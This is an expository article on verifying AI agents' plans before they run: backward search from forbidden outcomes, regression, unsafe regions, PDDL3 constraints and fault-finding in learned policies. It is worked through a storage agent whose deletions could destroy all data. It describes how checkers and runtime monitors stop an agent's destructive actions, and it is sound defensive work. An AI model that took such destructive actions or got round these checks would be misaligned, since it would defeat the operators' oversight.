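# Checking AI agents' plans by searching backward from forbidden outcomes

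## How a plan is checked backward from forbidden outcomes

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as deleting files, changing bookings, steering an aircraft or moving a robot arm. Many agents write out a plan before they start, and a separate program can check the plan while it is still easy to stop. One way to do this is backward checking. Someone first specifies which outcomes must never happen. The checker then works back from those outcomes through the actions that could cause them, to find the situations in which those actions would do so. A plan passes if it never includes an action in a situation where that action would lead to a forbidden outcome.

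Backward search is older than language models, and planning researchers, control engineers and software verifiers each have their own version of it and their own terms for it. For agents built on language models, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the ways of verifying a plan into four groups: model checking (a systematic search through a model of everything that can happen), static analysis of the plan's structure or code, theorem proving, and asking another language model to judge. Backward search belongs mainly with model checking. The first three methods are meant to produce a proof, while a language model's judgment is an opinion.

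### States, actions and the world model

A state describes everything about the world that the check takes into account at one moment. It need not be a position in space. In a tutorial from a University of Toronto robotics laboratory, Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) use the example of a Rubik's cube, where each arrangement is a state, each turn is an action, and one can ask which arrangements are one, two or three turns away. A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches ("if the test fails, stop"). A policy picks an action for every state, including states the agent was never meant to be in. The world model describes how actions change the state. People write it by hand, or a program learns it from data.

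Take an agent that looks after a storage volume, a block of disk space that an operator can delete with one command. Three facts matter:

- L: the live data exists.
- K: a backup exists.
- V: the backup is on the same volume as the live data.

Each fact is true or false, so there are eight states. The agent has three actions for now. *Make backup* is possible when L holds and K does not. It makes K true, and it also makes V true because the copy is stored on the same volume. *Move backup* is possible when K holds, and it makes V false. *Delete volume* is always possible. It makes L false and, if V holds, also makes K false, a conditional effect that the whole example depends on.

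The forbidden set contains the states that someone has declared must never occur. Here, those are the states with neither live data nor a backup, written ¬L ∧ ¬K, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and" (∨, used below, means "or"). Two of the eight states qualify, because V can take either value. V means nothing when there is no backup, but leaving it in keeps the counting simple. The forbidden set is rarely as easy to write down as it is in this world of three facts. Kuwajerwala and Chen point out that even a stationary car may be in an unsafe state if it is blocking another vehicle in a crowded intersection.

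One can now ask whether this plan enters the forbidden set, whether any plan could enter it from the current state, and whether the agent can still avoid it. These questions are easy to confuse, but each requires its own computation, and in the storage example the answers differ.

### Following one plan backward

The basic operation is the preimage. For an action *a* and a set of states *X*, it is the set of states from which *a* can lead into *X*:

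Pre(*a*, *X*) = { *s* : *a* is possible in *s*, and at least one outcome of *a* in *s* lies in *X* }

For actions with several possible outcomes, Jensen and Veloso (2011), in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, distinguish the ordinary or weak preimage, where at least one outcome lands in *X*, from the strong preimage, where every outcome does. Their example is a robot lifting a block while a baby hits the robot, which may or may not break it. A planner needs the strong preimage to guarantee reaching its goal, but a checker looking for disasters needs the weak one, since one possible bad outcome is enough to reject the action.

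Listing states one by one soon becomes impractical, but a single formula can represent millions of them. Regression computes the preimage using formulas. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) describes regressing a formula through an action as producing a second formula that holds before the action if and only if the first holds after it. In the paper's robot football example, regressing "ball in goal" through "drive to goal" gives "have ball". This step manipulates symbols without needing the robot's current position, and the resulting condition can be tested against any state.

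The recipe is short. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, take it over from earlier work by Rintanen. To regress a formula through action *a*, replace every fact *f* in it by

[*a* makes *f* true] ∨ ( *f* ∧ ¬[*a* makes *f* false] )

where each square bracket holds the condition under which *a* has that effect. In words: *f* is true afterwards if the action brought it about, or if it was true already and the action left it alone.

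Now regress ¬L ∧ ¬K through *delete volume*. Deletion never makes L true and always makes it false, so L becomes plain "false". Deletion never makes K true, and makes it false exactly when V holds, so K becomes K ∧ ¬V. Substituting:

R(¬L ∧ ¬K, *delete volume*) = ¬false ∧ ¬(K ∧ ¬V) = ¬K ∨ V

So deletion leads to the forbidden outcome if there is no backup, or if the backup is on the volume. A human operator could have worked this out, but here it follows mechanically from the description of the action, which is what makes the method useful in a system with four hundred facts and sixty actions.

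To check a whole plan, start at its end and move toward its beginning, one action at a time. Since the agent must stay out of the forbidden set throughout, each step adds the forbidden condition φ again:

danger after the last step = φ

danger before step *i* = φ ∨ R(danger after step *i*, action *i*)

For the plan "make backup, delete volume", the danger condition before the deletion is ¬K ∨ V, as just computed. Regressing it through *make backup*, which sets both K and V to true, gives ¬true ∨ true, which is true. The plan therefore destroys everything from any starting state in which it can run, even though it looks prudent.

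Adding a move between the two steps gives the plan "make backup, move it off the volume, delete volume". The condition before the deletion is again ¬K ∨ V. Moving the backup makes V false, so only ¬K remains before the move. Making the backup makes K true, so ¬K becomes false and only φ remains before the first step. The plan therefore fails only from a state that was already forbidden, and *make backup* is impossible there because it needs live data to copy. The plan passes, and the check has covered the state after every step.

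φ must be added at every step because a later action can hide an earlier forbidden state. Suppose the agent could also import a fresh dataset, which makes L true again. The plan "delete volume, import dataset" ends with live data in place, so a check of the final state alone would accept it, even though the original data was permanently lost before the import. With φ added at each step, the danger condition before the deletion is still ¬K ∨ V, and the checker rejects the plan for an agent that has no backup.

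If a plan tests a condition and then takes one of two branches, a state before the test is dangerous if the condition holds and the first branch is dangerous, or if the condition fails and the second branch is dangerous. This suggests a repair for any plan that deletes the volume: test for K ∧ ¬V (the negation of the fatal condition), delete if it holds, and otherwise stop. The test then contradicts the condition under which deleting is dangerous, so the deleting branch adds no danger and the guarded plan is safe from every state outside the forbidden set. *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* covers the harder case in which the agent does not know the facts and has to sense them. To check a policy, the checker works backward in the same way but follows only the action that the policy picks in each state.

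### Searching back through every action

The question whether *any* plan can enter the forbidden set calls for something broader, because no particular sequence is on the table. Take the forbidden set *F* and keep adding the preimages under all actions together, written Pre(*B*):

B₀ = *F*

Bᵢ₊₁ = Bᵢ ∪ Pre(Bᵢ)

After *n* rounds, the set contains every state from which *n* or fewer actions can lead to a forbidden outcome. Ghilardi and Ranise (2010), in *Backward Reachability of Array-based Systems by SMT solving*, give the two conditions that stop the loop. If the set includes a starting state, the system is unsafe. When a round adds no new states, the search has reached a fixed point, and the system is safe if the set contains no starting state. The set at the fixed point is the backward reachable set.

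With finitely many states, the loop must end, because every round except the last adds at least one state. In an infinite system, it may run forever. For business processes that read and write data, *Formal Modeling and SMT-Based Parameterized Verification of Multi-Case Data-Aware BPMN* (2019) proves that backward search always detects an unsafe process and stops, but may never finish if the process is safe. While the search is still running, a user therefore can't tell whether the process is safe. The paper also identifies a restricted class of processes for which the search always finishes.

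In the storage example with the original three actions, the first round adds the states where deletion is fatal, ¬K ∨ V, which brings the set to six states. The second round adds nothing, because no action leads into the set from outside it. *Move backup* never leads into these six states, *make backup* does so only from states already in the set, and deletion leaves a backup stored elsewhere intact. The two states outside the set are those with a backup off the volume, and once the agent reaches either one, none of its actions can do lasting harm.

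Now suppose the agent also has the action *delete backup*, as any real storage agent would. This action makes K false. The first round now also adds the state where the live data is gone and the only backup is off-volume, since deleting that backup leaves no copy of the data. That brings the backward reachable set to seven states. The second round adds the eighth and last state, which has live data and an off-volume backup, because deleting either copy leads to a state already in the set.

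This answer is correct, because an agent able to delete the data and the backup can always delete both, but it is nearly useless. Every state in both the careful plan and the reckless plan is in the backward reachable set, so membership in the set doesn't distinguish them. A checker that rejected every plan containing a state in the set would also reject doing nothing, because the agent's starting state is already in it.

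Sometimes the right question is still the broad one of whether any sequence of actions could lead to a forbidden outcome. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010) applies this loop to permission rules to check whether some sequence of administrative changes could ever give a user a role that the user should not have. There is no submitted plan in that setting, and the concern is which changes an ill-intentioned person might combine. The broad question also suits an AI agent whose judgement is not trusted. If the backward reachable set includes the agent's starting state, safety depends on the agent's choices, and the remedy is to remove one of its available actions.

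### Whether the agent can still avoid it

The third question treats the agent's choices as a means of escape. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee staying out of the forbidden set from there, and the collection of such states is the unsafe region. To compute it, mark each forbidden state 1 and every other state 0, then update the states outside the forbidden set by

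*u*(*s*) ← min over actions *a* of ( max over outcomes *s′* of *u*(*s′*) )

until nothing changes. The maximum makes the world as unlucky as possible. The minimum lets the agent choose its best action. A state ends up with a 1 only if every available action might lead to another state with a 1.

This is also a backward search from the forbidden set, with a stricter condition for entry. Game theorists arrive at the same computation by imagining two players. In *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) a position where the opponent moves joins the losing set if one move leads into it, and a position where the protagonist moves joins only if all moves do. What remains outside is winning, and a winning strategy comes free: from any winning position, choose any move that stays among the winning positions. (Schmalz and Jain adapt a fast version of this procedure to planning, though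 on large problems there are too many unsafe states for it to be practical.)

If the storage agent is allowed to do nothing, it can wait forever in any state that is not forbidden, so the unsafe region contains only the two forbidden states. The other six states are safe, including the one where the only backup is on the volume to be deleted, because the agent never has to carry out the deletion.

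That changes if the agent is not the only source of danger. Suppose a clean-up job may delete the volume after any of the agent's moves, including waiting. The agent must then have a backup off the volume within one move. If a backup exists on the volume, the agent can move it off immediately and be safe. If no backup exists, the agent needs two moves, because a new backup is created on the volume and must then be moved off, and the job may delete the volume in between. So states with live data and no backup become unsafe, even though nothing bad has happened in them yet.

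| State | Forbidden | Backward reachable, agent cannot delete backups | Backward reachable, agent can delete backups | Unsafe, agent may do nothing | Unsafe, clean-up job may strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live data, backup on the volume | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Live data, backup elsewhere | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Live data, no backup (two states) | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No live data, backup on the volume | no | yes | yes | no | no |
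| No live data, backup elsewhere | no | no | yes | no | no |
| No live data, no backup (two states) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The unsafe region also helps to identify which action in a bad plan is at fault. Schmalz and Jain define a fault as a choice of action, in a safe state, that can lead to an unsafe one. In "make backup, delete volume", with no clean-up job running, the state after the backup is still safe because the agent could stop there, so the fault is the deletion. Regression through the plan showed that it was bound to reach the forbidden outcome from the start. The two results are consistent, because regression holds the remaining steps fixed, while the unsafe region allows the agent to choose different ones. The unsafe region is therefore more useful to a runtime monitor, a program that inspects each action just before it runs, and regression is more useful to a reviewer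 deciding whether to approve a finished plan.

### Forward search

A checker can also work forward from the present, applying each action to the current state and looking for forbidden states. For a single plan with a known starting state and actions with definite outcomes, this is a simulation, and there seems to be little reason to use another method. Backward checking is useful when the starting state is uncertain or the same check will be reused many times. The condition ¬K ∨ V, for example, is computed once and can then be used to check every future deletion in any plan.

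Mitchell proves in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that searching forward from the starting states and searching backward from the forbidden states give the same verdict on whether a system is safe under all possible inputs. The two searches are not equivalent when the question is whether some choice of inputs keeps the system safe. The backward set for this question contains the states from which every input leads to a forbidden state within the time allowed, and it gives the right answer. Mitchell proves that its forward counterpart gives no information. In one of his examples, a point moves steadily to the right and can veer up or down, toward or around an obstacle. The forward set overlaps the obstacle in a case where every starting point can avoid it, and misses the obstacle in a case where some starting points cannot. This happens because the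 forward set contains the places that every course of action reaches from somewhere in the starting region, and the starting point may differ from one course of action to the next.

That result concerns sets of states. A forward search that records which action led where can still determine whether the agent can avoid the forbidden outcomes. The algorithm that Schmalz and Jain recommend is a search of this type. It starts with a candidate policy, tries to prove it safe from the current state, and changes it only where the proof fails.

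The evidence on whether backward search is efficient is mixed. The paper on permission rules says backward sets are easier to mechanize than forward ones. Ghilardi and Ranise see an advantage in backward search because it is directed at the property being checked, but they add that it can explore large regions irrelevant to the answer, since it doesn't take into account which states can actually arise. They prune the search with invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the system actually visits. Planning researchers, whose programs search for a route to a goal, mostly abandoned backward search years ago because of its disadvantages, according to Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues in *Revisiting Regression in Planning*. But that is weak evidence about its value for checking plans, which requires ruling out every bad route rather than finding one good one.

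### Which errors an approximation allows

For all but small systems, the checker often cannot compute the exact set and has to estimate it. The direction of the error then matters. An over-approximation contains every state in the exact set and possibly others, while an under-approximation contains only states in the exact set but may miss some.

If the storage checker has no information about where backups are, V drops out of its model. A cautious modeller then writes that deleting the volume *may* destroy the backup. This expands the fatal condition for deletion from ¬K ∨ V to "always", an over-approximation, so the checker rejects every plan that deletes the volume. That includes the unsafe plan "make backup, delete volume", but also the plan that first moves the backup to safety. If an optimistic modeller instead writes that deletion doesn't affect backups, the fatal condition shrinks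 to ¬K, an under-approximation, and the checker accepts "make backup, delete volume".

A check is sound if it never passes a plan that breaks the specification, provided the world model is right. Over-approximating the dangerous states keeps the check sound but makes it reject some good plans. Kuwajerwala and Chen give the argument for forward search. If an over-estimate of the reachable states contains no unsafe state, the exact set cannot contain one either. Under-approximating the dangerous states makes the check unsound, but every alarm it raises is genuine, so it is reasonable to use for finding bugs, though not for approving plans.

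When one computes the *safe* states instead, an over-estimate is the dangerous error, because it accepts states from which the agent can no longer avoid a forbidden outcome. Authors who care about this tend to supply both under- and over-estimates. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) gives both, calling them inner and outer approximations, for physical systems subject to disturbances. The computation it needs grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, whereas Kuwajerwala and Chen describe grid-based methods that need exponentially more.

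None of this protects against a false world model. The optimistic modeller above would still approve a plan that loses all the data, even after an exact backward search. A proof about the model applies to the disk only if deletion works on the disk as the model describes.

### Turning a rule about order into a forbidden state

Many rules that organisations want an agent to follow concern the order of events, and these seem at first not to fit the method. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that verifies the plans of language-model agents, uses an example from an airline customer-service benchmark: "Check whether any flight has been flown before cancelling a reservation." A state in which the reservation is cancelled looks the same whether or not the agent checked first, so no set of such states captures the rule.

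We can handle this by recording the relevant past in the state. We add a fact S, "the check on this reservation has come back clear", which starts false and becomes true when the clear result arrives. Let C be "the agent has cancelled the reservation". The forbidden set is now C ∧ ¬S, and the method above applies. Regressing this set through *cancel* replaces C with true and leaves ¬S, so cancelling leads to a forbidden state exactly when no clear check is on record.

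The plan "check, cancel" still fails, as it should, because if the check finds that a flight has been flown, S stays false and the agent cancels anyway. The plan "check, then cancel if clear and refuse otherwise" passes. If an agent cancels first and checks afterwards, S may be true by the end, but the state right after the cancellation is C ∧ ¬S, so a checker that examines every step catches the violation.

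Mantenoglou and colleagues do this mechanically for a whole class of rules of the form "before this, that". Their compilers add a fact recording that the required condition has been seen, and block any violation of the order while that fact is false. The verifier from He and colleagues keeps fuller records, logging every call with its inputs, result and step number, and noting which results each value came from. It carries this information forward through the plan, whereas regression works backward, but both rely on adding information to the state. However, each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, and a rule that applies to every reservation separately needs one such fact per reservation.

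In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studies the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, and needs only one two-valued variable to record whether a read has occurred. The rules that can be handled this way are those whose every violation shows up at a definite moment, after finitely many steps, in a single run of the system. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties.

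Some reasonable demands are not safety properties. "No user is denied the service for ever" has no moment of violation, because access might always come later. Limiting the wait to a set number of seconds turns the demand into a safety property that a clock in the state can track. Secrecy is harder to convert. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on how its output would have differed had the secret been different, so checking for a leak means comparing several possible runs, and no state in a single run can be marked as the leak. Schneider notes that mechanisms meant to stop leaks by watching a single run enforce a stricter rule, which implies secrecy but also forbids some harmless behaviour.

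## Planning programs that accept "never do this" constraints

A planning program, or planner, takes a world model, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A planner given only a goal does not distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples. A robot told to fill a pothole fills it, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

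The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version of it that a planner could apply without too much computation. They considered giving the planner a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world, but the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They also considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless, but judged that intractable. They settled on two narrower conditions that a planner can test while building the plan.

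### Conditions the agent must not disturb, and conditions it must restore

The first condition, dont-disturb(*C*), tells the agent not to make *C* false wherever *C* was true at the start. For every state *sⱼ* that the plan passes through, and every way of filling in the variables in *C*:

if *C* holds in the starting state *s*₀, then *C* holds in *sⱼ*

To protect files without a backup, *C* says of each file *f* that it is on tape or still exists.

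A dont-disturb condition differs from a forbidden set because it depends on the starting state. Suppose *C* says that all of a user's files are protected from reading, and one of them is already readable. The agent does not have to fix that file, but it must not expose any others. Dont-disturb conditions also can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. By contrast, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of conditions that must hold throughout is consistent.

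The planner enforces the condition each time it considers adding an action. It compares every effect of the action with every protected condition and works out when the effect would break it. If an action makes P false and the agent must not disturb P ∨ Q, for example, the harm occurs when Q is false. Unless it can rule out any conflict, the planner has four options:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
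- *Confront*: the effect happens only under some condition, so the planner makes that condition false first.
- *Evade*: the planner regresses the requirement "no violation afterwards" through the action, and adds the result as something to achieve beforehand.
- *Refuse*: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way.

In Weld and Etzioni's example, the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Disavowing won't work because the file exists, and confronting won't work because deletion removes the file unconditionally. The planner can copy the file to tape first or refuse to delete it.

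The storage agent from the previous section needs two of the repairs at once. Its protected condition is L ∨ K (live data or a backup exists). Deleting the volume makes L false, which is harmful if K is false afterwards. The planner evades this harm by regressing K through the deletion, which gives K ∧ ¬V, where V means that the backup is on the volume. Deletion also makes K false when V holds, and the planner confronts that effect by making V false. Both repairs lead to the same preparation, a backup stored off the volume.

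Each test is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the protected condition. The tests' impact on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, but the planner may then have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

The second condition, restore(*C*), only has to hold at the end. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterward. The user's goal overrides a restore condition, so if the only way to do the job leaves one file uncompressed, the agent should still do it. But a dont-disturb condition overrides the goal, so an agent that can free disk space only by deleting unarchived files should refuse the job.

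To satisfy restore conditions, the planner first finds a safe plan and then adds clean-up goals for whatever the plan has disturbed. This can fail when either of two safe actions would reach the goal and the planner has already picked the one whose effects cannot be undone. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they tried, which they say is largely because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. They published no measurements. They also assumed that the agent knows the starting state completely, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has one definite outcome. Later research on side effects addresses harms that nobody thought to list as conditions.

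### Constraints on the whole trajectory

Planners today mostly read problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Its third version, PDDL3, arrived with the fifth International Planning Competition and added constraints on the trajectory, which is the full sequence of states a plan passes through. Three of them express prohibitions:

- *always φ*: φ is true in every state, including the first.
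- *at-most-once φ*: φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch of states.
- *sometime-before φ ψ*: if φ is true in some state, ψ was true in an earlier one.

Two more PDDL3 constraints, *sometime* and *sometime-after*, require something to happen. A forbidden set *F* becomes the constraint *always* ¬*F*. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which trains language models to plan for robots, uses PDDL3 to express the rule that no block may ever rest on a fragile block. Unlike dont-disturb, *always* makes no exception for conditions that already hold at the start. If a block is already on a fragile one when the robot is switched on, no plan satisfies the constraint.

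### Compiling a constraint into the actions

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents TCORE, a program that rewrites the actions so that an ordinary planner, without modification, cannot break these constraints. TCORE first checks the starting state and reports the problem as unsolvable if that state already breaks an *always* or *sometime-before* constraint. Then, for each action *a* and each constraint, it uses regression to find the condition under which *a* would break the constraint, and adds the negation of that condition to what *a* requires before it can run.

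For constraints that depend on the past, TCORE adds a fact, seen(φ), that becomes true when φ first holds and stays true from then on. In the table, R(φ, *a*) is the result of regressing φ through *a*.

| Constraint | Condition that blocks action *a* | New effect of action *a* |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | R(¬φ, *a*) | none |
| at-most-once φ | R(φ, *a*) ∧ seen(φ) ∧ ¬φ | if R(φ, *a*), make seen(φ) true |
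| sometime-before φ ψ | R(φ, *a*) ∧ ¬seen(ψ) | if R(ψ, *a*), make seen(ψ) true |

In the middle row, TCORE blocks an action that would make φ true again after it had become false. For *sometime* and *sometime-after*, TCORE adds a fact that records whether the constraint is currently met and makes that fact part of the goal, without blocking any actions.

Take *delete volume* again, which so far has no preconditions. The first rule is *always* (L ∨ K). Regressing its negation through the deletion gives ¬K ∨ V, as before, so the action gains the precondition K ∧ ¬V. Now add a second rule, that a test of the backup must succeed before the live data goes. Let T mean "a test restore has worked", and let a new action, *test backup*, make T true whenever a backup exists. The rule is *sometime-before* ¬L T. Deletion always makes L false, so regressing ¬L through it gives "true", and the blocking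 condition is simply ¬seen(T). The rewritten action is:

*delete volume*: possible when K ∧ ¬V ∧ seen(T)

*Test backup* now also makes seen(T) true. The other actions don't change, because none of them can break either rule. When the data is live and has no backup, the planner now has two shortest plans for clearing the volume. One is "make backup, move backup, test backup, delete volume". The other tests the backup before moving it, which the rule as written allows, although the operator may well have wanted the copy tested in its final location.

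TCORE regresses each constraint through just one action and never computes the backward reachable set. One step is enough here because only the agent's actions change the state, so blocking every action that would enter the forbidden set keeps the agent out of it. It would not be enough with the clean-up job from the previous section, which can delete the volume on its own. TCORE also doesn't identify dead ends, which are states from which every remaining route to the goal breaks a rule. The planner finds those by searching.

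To test the method, Bonassi and colleagues built 416 problems in five domains from the competition. The competition's problems had preferences instead of hard constraints, so the team ran existing planners on them and turned the preferences each plan satisfied into constraints. This ensured that every problem had a solution. With 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem, a standard planner using TCORE solved 311. The best competing compiler, which translates constraints into automata (small machines that track progress through a rule), solved 235, and OPTIC, a planner that handles PDDL3 directly, solved 228. Three other systems solved 143, 50 and 19.

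The totals combine domains with very different results. In Rover, TCORE solved 92 of 94 problems and the automaton compiler solved 35. In TPP, TCORE solved 22 of 98 and the automaton compiler solved 58. TCORE has to *ground* a problem before compiling it, writing out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects the action could apply to. On several TPP problems, it did not finish this step.

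Mantenoglou and colleagues built two compilers to remove this bottleneck by leaving the actions general. LiftedTCORE regresses constraints through actions whose objects are still variables. LCC avoids regression by letting an action break a constraint and then blocking every action after it, so the search abandons that line one step late. On 280 new problems, TCORE's output averaged about 21,000 actions and reached 411,000 in the largest case, while the new compilers' output averaged seven or eight. The number of problems solved hardly changed, with 246 for LCC, 245 for TCORE and 238 for LiftedTCORE. An older compiler that also avoids grounding could run on only five of the seven domains. It solved 158 of the 200 problems in those five, and the other three compilers solved between 165 and 173.

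So a planner can enforce these constraints without regression, though regression often reduces search. In one set of problems about quantum circuits, the planner examined about 224 states on average with LiftedTCORE and more than 408,000 with LCC, though in some other sets it examined fewer with LCC. But regression produces longer conditions, which take longer to evaluate at each state. With hundreds of constraints, the original TCORE did best because it adds conditions only to the copies of an action that can affect each constraint.

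Automata have also improved as an alternative. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a paper on planning robot tasks and movements together, compiles constraints through automata of bounded size. For a fixed domain, the overhead grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. Its tests on published PDDL3 problems went up to 128 constraints at once.

### Rules that refer to the past

PDDL3's constraints cannot be nested inside each other, and some ordinary rules need more than a fact that, once true, stays true forever. Suppose the live data must not disappear while a legal hold is in force, and lawyers may place and lift holds repeatedly. A record that someone once placed a hold doesn't show whether one is in force now.

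Pure-past temporal logic can express this. It describes a trajectory by looking back from the current state, with two basic operators: Y φ ("yesterday") means that φ was true one step ago, and φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true in every state after that. A hold is in force when ¬lifted S placed is true. The operator unfolds into a condition on the present and a single remembered value:

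φ S ψ = ψ ∨ ( φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ) )

In the example, a hold is in force if someone is placing it now, or if it was in force one step ago and nobody is lifting it now. One extra fact, updated after each action, records whether the hold was in force one step ago, so the planner never has to look through the history.

Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2023), turned this into a compiler called Plan4Past. It adds no actions, and the number of facts it adds grows at most in proportion to the length of the rule. Earlier compilers for rules about the future could make the problem exponentially larger, or needed additional actions that lengthened the plans. With a rule about the future, the planner has to guess what will happen, instead of just looking up what already has. Over finite plans, the two kinds of logic can express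 the same rules, but the best known translation between them takes triply exponential time, so getting the benefit requires writing the rule in terms of the past from the start. The paper provides ready-made translations for PDDL3 constraints.

The same approach extends to actions with uncertain outcomes, and there regression ran into trouble. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Shielded FOND* (2024), tested rules on a cleaning robot whose cleaning sometimes fails, on a coffee-delivery robot that may spill, and on stacks of blocks. The cleaning robot had to keep a reserve of battery, for example, or finish a room before leaving it. The planner had to find a policy that reaches the goal without breaking the rule, however the actions turn out. The team compared three ways of handing it the rule, on 56 problems:

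- Treating the rule as part of the goal solved 31.
- Blocking all further actions once the rule has been broken solved 52.
- Using regression to block any action with an outcome that would break the rule solved 47.

Regression explored fewer states on average than the second method but was slower because it had to describe every possible outcome of every action. It added as many as 17,332 auxiliary definitions on average, compared with 41 for the second method. The second method's delay in detecting violations is harmless during planning, since the violation happens only in a simulated branch that the planner then discards. If an agent is already acting, the violation would be real, and the paper notes that regression becomes necessary in that case.

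### Asking the planner for a bad plan

The methods so far make a planner avoid violations. A tester can also use the planner to search for a plan that both reaches the goal and breaks the safety property. Any plan it finds is a counterexample. If an exhaustive search finds none, the world model allows no unsafe plan for that goal.

Suppose the storage agent's designer tries to make deletion safe by hand and gives *delete volume* the precondition K, "a backup exists". The tester asks for a plan that ends with the live data gone and at some point leaves neither data nor backup. The planner returns "make backup, delete volume", which shows that K alone doesn't make deletion safe. After the designer changes the precondition to K ∧ ¬V, the planner finds no such plan.

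Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, explain why a search for unsafe plans should include the planning goal. In their cave-diving model, each swim and each photograph uses one oxygen tank, and the diver must never be stranded underwater without oxygen. When they asked the tools only for a violation, the diver in the resulting plan prepared a single tank, entered the water, swam to the first location and drowned. They argue that no planner would propose this, because it achieves nothing. With "photograph the first location" as the goal, the diver took the photograph and then drowned. The tools reported that no unsafe plan existed only when the goal also required the diver to return to the surface and the search stopped as soon as the goal was reached. Shrinah and Eder worry that designers who see the first two results will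 tighten a model that was fine, and may introduce real errors by doing so.

That argument assumes the planner never adds unnecessary steps. Shrinah and Eder limit their result to such planners and count a violation only if the plan contains no unnecessary steps. An agent built on a language model may well take a pointless, dangerous step on the way to its goal, so the request without a goal is safer for that kind of agent.

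Their result also covers only one goal and one starting state at a time. Even if the repaired storage agent can also delete backups, it passes the test for "clear the volume", because the plan ends with a copy stored elsewhere. If its next task is to free space on the backup store, it could delete the last copy. The tester would have to repeat the request for each goal and each state the agent might start from. Shrinah and Eder expect this to be practical when there are few possible goals.

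### Checking one plan and searching for one

Checking a finished plan from a known starting state takes little work because the checker only has to simulate the plan. A plan of ten actions passes through eleven states, so checking twenty *always* constraints takes 220 tests. Rules about the past add little work. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues show in *Planning for temporally extended goals in pure-past linear temporal logic* (2025), the journal version of the Plan4Past work, that the check needs only the current state and the extra facts that the compiler adds. The check can become much harder if the starting state is uncertain. The checker must then work out whether any possible starting state satisfies the danger condition, and no known method does that quickly for every formula.

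Deciding whether *any* plan reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. A world described by 400 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹²⁰ states, and in some planning problems the shortest plan passes through a large share of the states, as a counter runs through all its values before reaching the last.

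Planning with pure-past rules is PSPACE-complete when actions have definite outcomes, just as it is without the rules. When outcomes are uncertain, it is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and rules about the future make it exponentially harder still. Searching for an unsafe plan is also a planning problem, so proving that a model permits none can be as hard as planning, even though checking any particular plan is easy.

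This difference in computing effort is a reason to let an unreliable program propose plans and a reliable one check them. *LexiCon* (2025) is a benchmark that adds temporal constraints to existing planning problems and puts the problems into ordinary language. The language models of the time, including GPT-5, o3 and R1, did worse on it as the constraints became more demanding. *SLoSa* (2026) trains a small language model to write plans for robots and uses a separate verifier to judge them. The verifier first checks that the whole plan can run, then tests the resulting states against the PDDL3 constraints.

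## Learned policies and the cost of propagating unsafe states

A planner chooses only actions that its world model allows, so tightening the model is enough to keep it out of the forbidden set. This doesn't work for a learned policy, which is usually a neural network trained by trial and error to pick an action in every state, with rewards for reaching goals and penalties for failures. The penalties discourage failures but don't rule them out, so the trained policy has to be tested. A group at Saarland University does this by running policies in a world model where actions can have several outcomes. The group also tried propagating danger backward from the forbidden states. This method has the best worst-case running time of those they compared, but it ran out of memory in practice.

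### Finding the decision that was at fault

A policy isn't necessarily to blame when it reaches a forbidden state. *Debugging a Policy* proposed counting a failure against a policy only if some other policy would have done better. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, apply this to safety. A car's policy has a bug if it accelerates toward a wall, but not if an object hits the car and the car had no way of avoiding it. But this definition also counts every earlier state of the drive toward the wall as a bug, including the corner the car turned 27 steps before, because a better policy could have avoided the wall from there too.

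They look for faults, meaning choices that can take the agent from a safe state into the unsafe region. The search starts with fuzzing, which means running the policy many times and steering the uncertain outcomes toward the forbidden set. Each run that ends in a forbidden state becomes a test case. The program then goes through the states of that run from last to first and checks whether a safe policy exists from each one. It found at least one fault in 86% of the test cases, and in nearly all of those it found exactly one.

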